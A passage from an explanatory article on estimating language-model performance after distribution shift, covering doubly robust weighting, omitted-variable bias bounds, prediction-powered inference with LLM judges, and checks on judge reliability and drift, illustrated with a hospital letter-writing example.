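The doubly robust method did much better, though even its best version fell short of 95% on DICES. The experiments were partly simulated, with GPT-5 supplying the "human" ratings for PRISM. The PRISM half of the test therefore concerns the statistics more than real raters. Guerdan and colleagues also had to assume that a given kind of rater would rate the same content the same way before and after the shift.

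Weighting alone was off by about 25 points on PRISM's 100-point scale, while the plain average was off by only 1.3. The weighting formula doesn't rescale the weights to average 1, which may explain much of the error, since weights that are too small on average pull every score towards zero. Checking the average weight before reweighting ratings would catch this problem.

### Variables that nobody recorded

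The 15-point fall on rare cases may itself come from a change in the mix of cases. Suppose some rare cases involve patients with one illness and others involve patients with several, but the hospital didn't record which. The model succeeds on 70% of letters for the first group and 30% for the second. Last year a quarter of the rare cases involved several illnesses, which gives a success rate of 60%. This year five-eighths do, which gives 45%. The model's success rate within each group hasn't changed, but an evaluator who records only "common" and "rare" will overestimate this year's success by 9 points.

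Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, give a limit on this error. Some omitted variables lie outside the text, such as who wrote it. Others are in the text but get lost when a computer reduces it to a list of numbers. The bias in the doubly robust estimate is at most

$$|\text{bias}|\le\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

| Term | Meaning | Where it comes from |
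|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | Typical size of the predictor's errors on evaluated items (root mean square) | The data |
| $\nu$ | Square root of the average squared weight | The data |
| $C_Y$ | Its square is the share of the predictor's squared error that the omitted variables would explain | An assumption |
| $C_D$ | Its square is the proportional rise in the average squared weight if the weights included the omitted variables | An assumption |
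| $\rho$ | Correlation between the changes the omitted variables would make to the predictions and to the weights | An assumption |

(The paper prints $\rho$ as a squared correlation, but the inequality follows from the definitions only if it is the correlation itself, ignoring the sign.)

In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.258. The average squared weight is 3.78, which is also the factor by which weighting shrank the sample from 1,000 to 265, so $\nu$ is 1.94. The data alone therefore limit the bias to about 50 points times the three unknown terms. Someone who knew about the patients' other illnesses could calculate that $\rho$ is 1, $C_Y$ is 0.212 and $C_D$ is 0.845. Multiplying all five terms gives 0.09, the full 9 points. Squaring $C_Y$ gives 0.045, so a variable that explains less than 5% of the remaining variation in success is enough to account for the difference between 74% and 65%. Its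 effect is large because the new users have far more patients with other illnesses.

Lin and colleagues tested the bound on GPT-4.1, using the MATH problems as the source and MATH-Perturb as the target. MATH-Perturb alters MATH problems either by changing only the numbers or by making a new method necessary. The ordinary doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both kinds of problem, and more so for those that required a new method. Lin and colleagues then increased the assumed product $\rho C_YC_D$ until the bound reached GPT-4.1's true score. The omitted variables had to be much stronger for the new-method problems than for those that only changed the numbers. This was true for each of the text-analysis tools they used to produce the predictions and weights.

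This calculation used the answers to the altered problems, so it is useful for measuring how much an estimate had missed, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the drop. GPT-4.1 itself, used as one of the text-analysis tools, seemed least affected by omitted variables. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that it recognises the difference in logic between the two sets. It may instead have recognised the original problems, which Lin and colleagues expect were in its training data.

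They also trained simple linear models to minimise the worst case that the bound allows. On Amazon reviews with some variables deliberately hidden, the method helped more when the hidden variables were stronger. On real data, raising the assumed value of $\rho C_YC_D$ improved performance up to a point and then worsened it. The best value was about 0.8 for judging the emotion of sentences and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech on a different website, so no single default value is safe.

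An evaluator without labels from use can choose a value by leaving out a variable that she does have and measuring how strong it would have been as an omitted variable. The hospital could drop the patient's age, for example, but it would still have to judge whether anything it failed to record is likely to matter more. The bound also requires that every kind of input in use had some chance of appearing in the evaluation, so it does not cover questions about a tax law passed after the evaluation.

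### Correcting an LLM judge with human labels

An LLM judge can score every letter the hospital produces, while doctors can grade only a few hundred. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to combine the two. If the judge gives item $i$ the score $f_i$ and a person gives it $y_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j),$$

where the first sum covers all $N$ items and the second covers the $n$ that people also graded. This is the doubly robust formula with the judge as the predictor and every weight set to 1.

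Suppose an automatic judge passes 85% of 10,000 letters. On a random 200 of them, it passes 86% and doctors pass 78%. Subtracting that 8-point gap from 85% gives an estimate that doctors would pass 77% of all the letters. If the judge and the doctors disagreed on 12% of the 200 letters, this estimate is about as precise as one based on 295 doctors' grades alone. The 10,000 automatic scores therefore add about as much precision as 95 more doctors' grades would.

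A poor judge, such as one that disagreed with the doctors on 30% of letters and was still 8 points too generous, would make the estimate less precise than using the doctors' 200 grades alone. Kawano and colleagues found the same problem with weak predictors on benchmark questions, where the typical error rose from 8.2 points with labels alone to 10.6 when the predictions were added. The refinement PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a number $\lambda$ estimated from the data, which falls towards zero when the judge is uninformative. A similar adjustment brought the error back to about 8 points.

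Sometimes the hospital only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use human labels to estimate how often the judge flags bad outputs and how often it wrongly flags good ones, then adjust the limit to match. If it flags 90% of bad letters and 20% of good ones, a true failure rate of 25% would appear as

0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 20 = 37.5%.

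The letters pass if the judge flags clearly fewer than that. Feng and colleagues use 100 human labels and 10,000 judge scores in one simulation. With those sizes, about 98% of the variance in this example would come from the human labels, so running the judge on more letters would barely reduce it.

### Checking the judge again after a shift

However bad the judge is, prediction-powered inference is right on average if the graded items are a random sample of the ones being scored, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves. A shift breaks that condition, even if the judge is as reliable as before. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) simulates a judge that passes 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Applied to the common and rare cases, it would give:

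| | True success | Judge's figure | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 91.5% | 84.9% | +6.6 |
| This year's use | 65% | 69% | −4 |

Applying last year's correction to this year's scores would give 75.6%, which is further from the true value than the judge's uncorrected figure.

The original paper on prediction-powered inference shows that an evaluator who knows the new mix of cases can weight the old correction to match it. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) does something similar for language models. But this weighting would also miss the drop in performance on rare cases.

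Another correction starts from the judge's error rates. If $\hat p$ is the share of outputs it passes, $q_1$ the share of good ones it passes and $q_0$ the share of bad ones it rejects, then

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

This gives 65% for this year's use, but only because the example assumes that the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

The reliability of LLM judges varies a great deal. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human judgements in 20 datasets. GPT-4o's agreement with people (kappa) was 0.84 for judging which of two answers followed an instruction, 0.58 when the worse answer was made or chosen to look good, 0.01 for the safety of medical replies and −0.24 for the safety of one set of conversations. Disagreement among the human raters explains part of that last figure, since a single rater's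 agreement with the group was only 0.27. The models are old, but the advice to check a judge against people on each new task still applies.

A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people are chosen. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had one judge score 1,600 news summaries that two groups had already rated. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, depending on the quality judged, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. A larger judge agreed better with the experts but no better with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. The experts had also seen each other's first scores before settling on their own, and the study can't show which group was right. A hospital that validates a judge against doctors' grades of its letters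 therefore learns little about how patients would rate them.

A judge can grade one model's answers more accurately than another's, even on the same questions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two small models' answers to biology questions. The judge's quality, $J=q_0+q_1-1$, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's, where 0 means the verdicts carry no information and 1 means they are perfect.

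| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen |
|---|---|
| True answers | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 |
| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 |
| PPI++ with separate human labels for each model | +14.9 |

The shared correction made the error worse because it divides by $J$, which magnifies a small mismatch when $J$ is small. Separate labels gave the right winner but exaggerated its lead. In mathematics, where $J$ was between 0.40 and 0.52, the last method gave an estimate within about a point of the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and drawing a weaker conclusion when $J$ is low. A hospital that replaces its letter-writing model should have doctors grade some of the new model's letters before relying on the judge's comparison.

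The judge can also change when its developer updates it. To detect this, Li has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. Since the items stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the judge. The method detected an update from one version of Gemini to another in all 60 simulated runs. A common alternative, repeating a standard significance test after each new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

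A fixed set can't reveal that an unchanged judge is failing on new kinds of input. If this year's letters concern patients with several illnesses and the fixed set has no such letters, the judge could pass every bad new letter while its scores on the fixed set stay the same. To catch this, the hospital would have to keep sending a random sample of new letters to its doctors.
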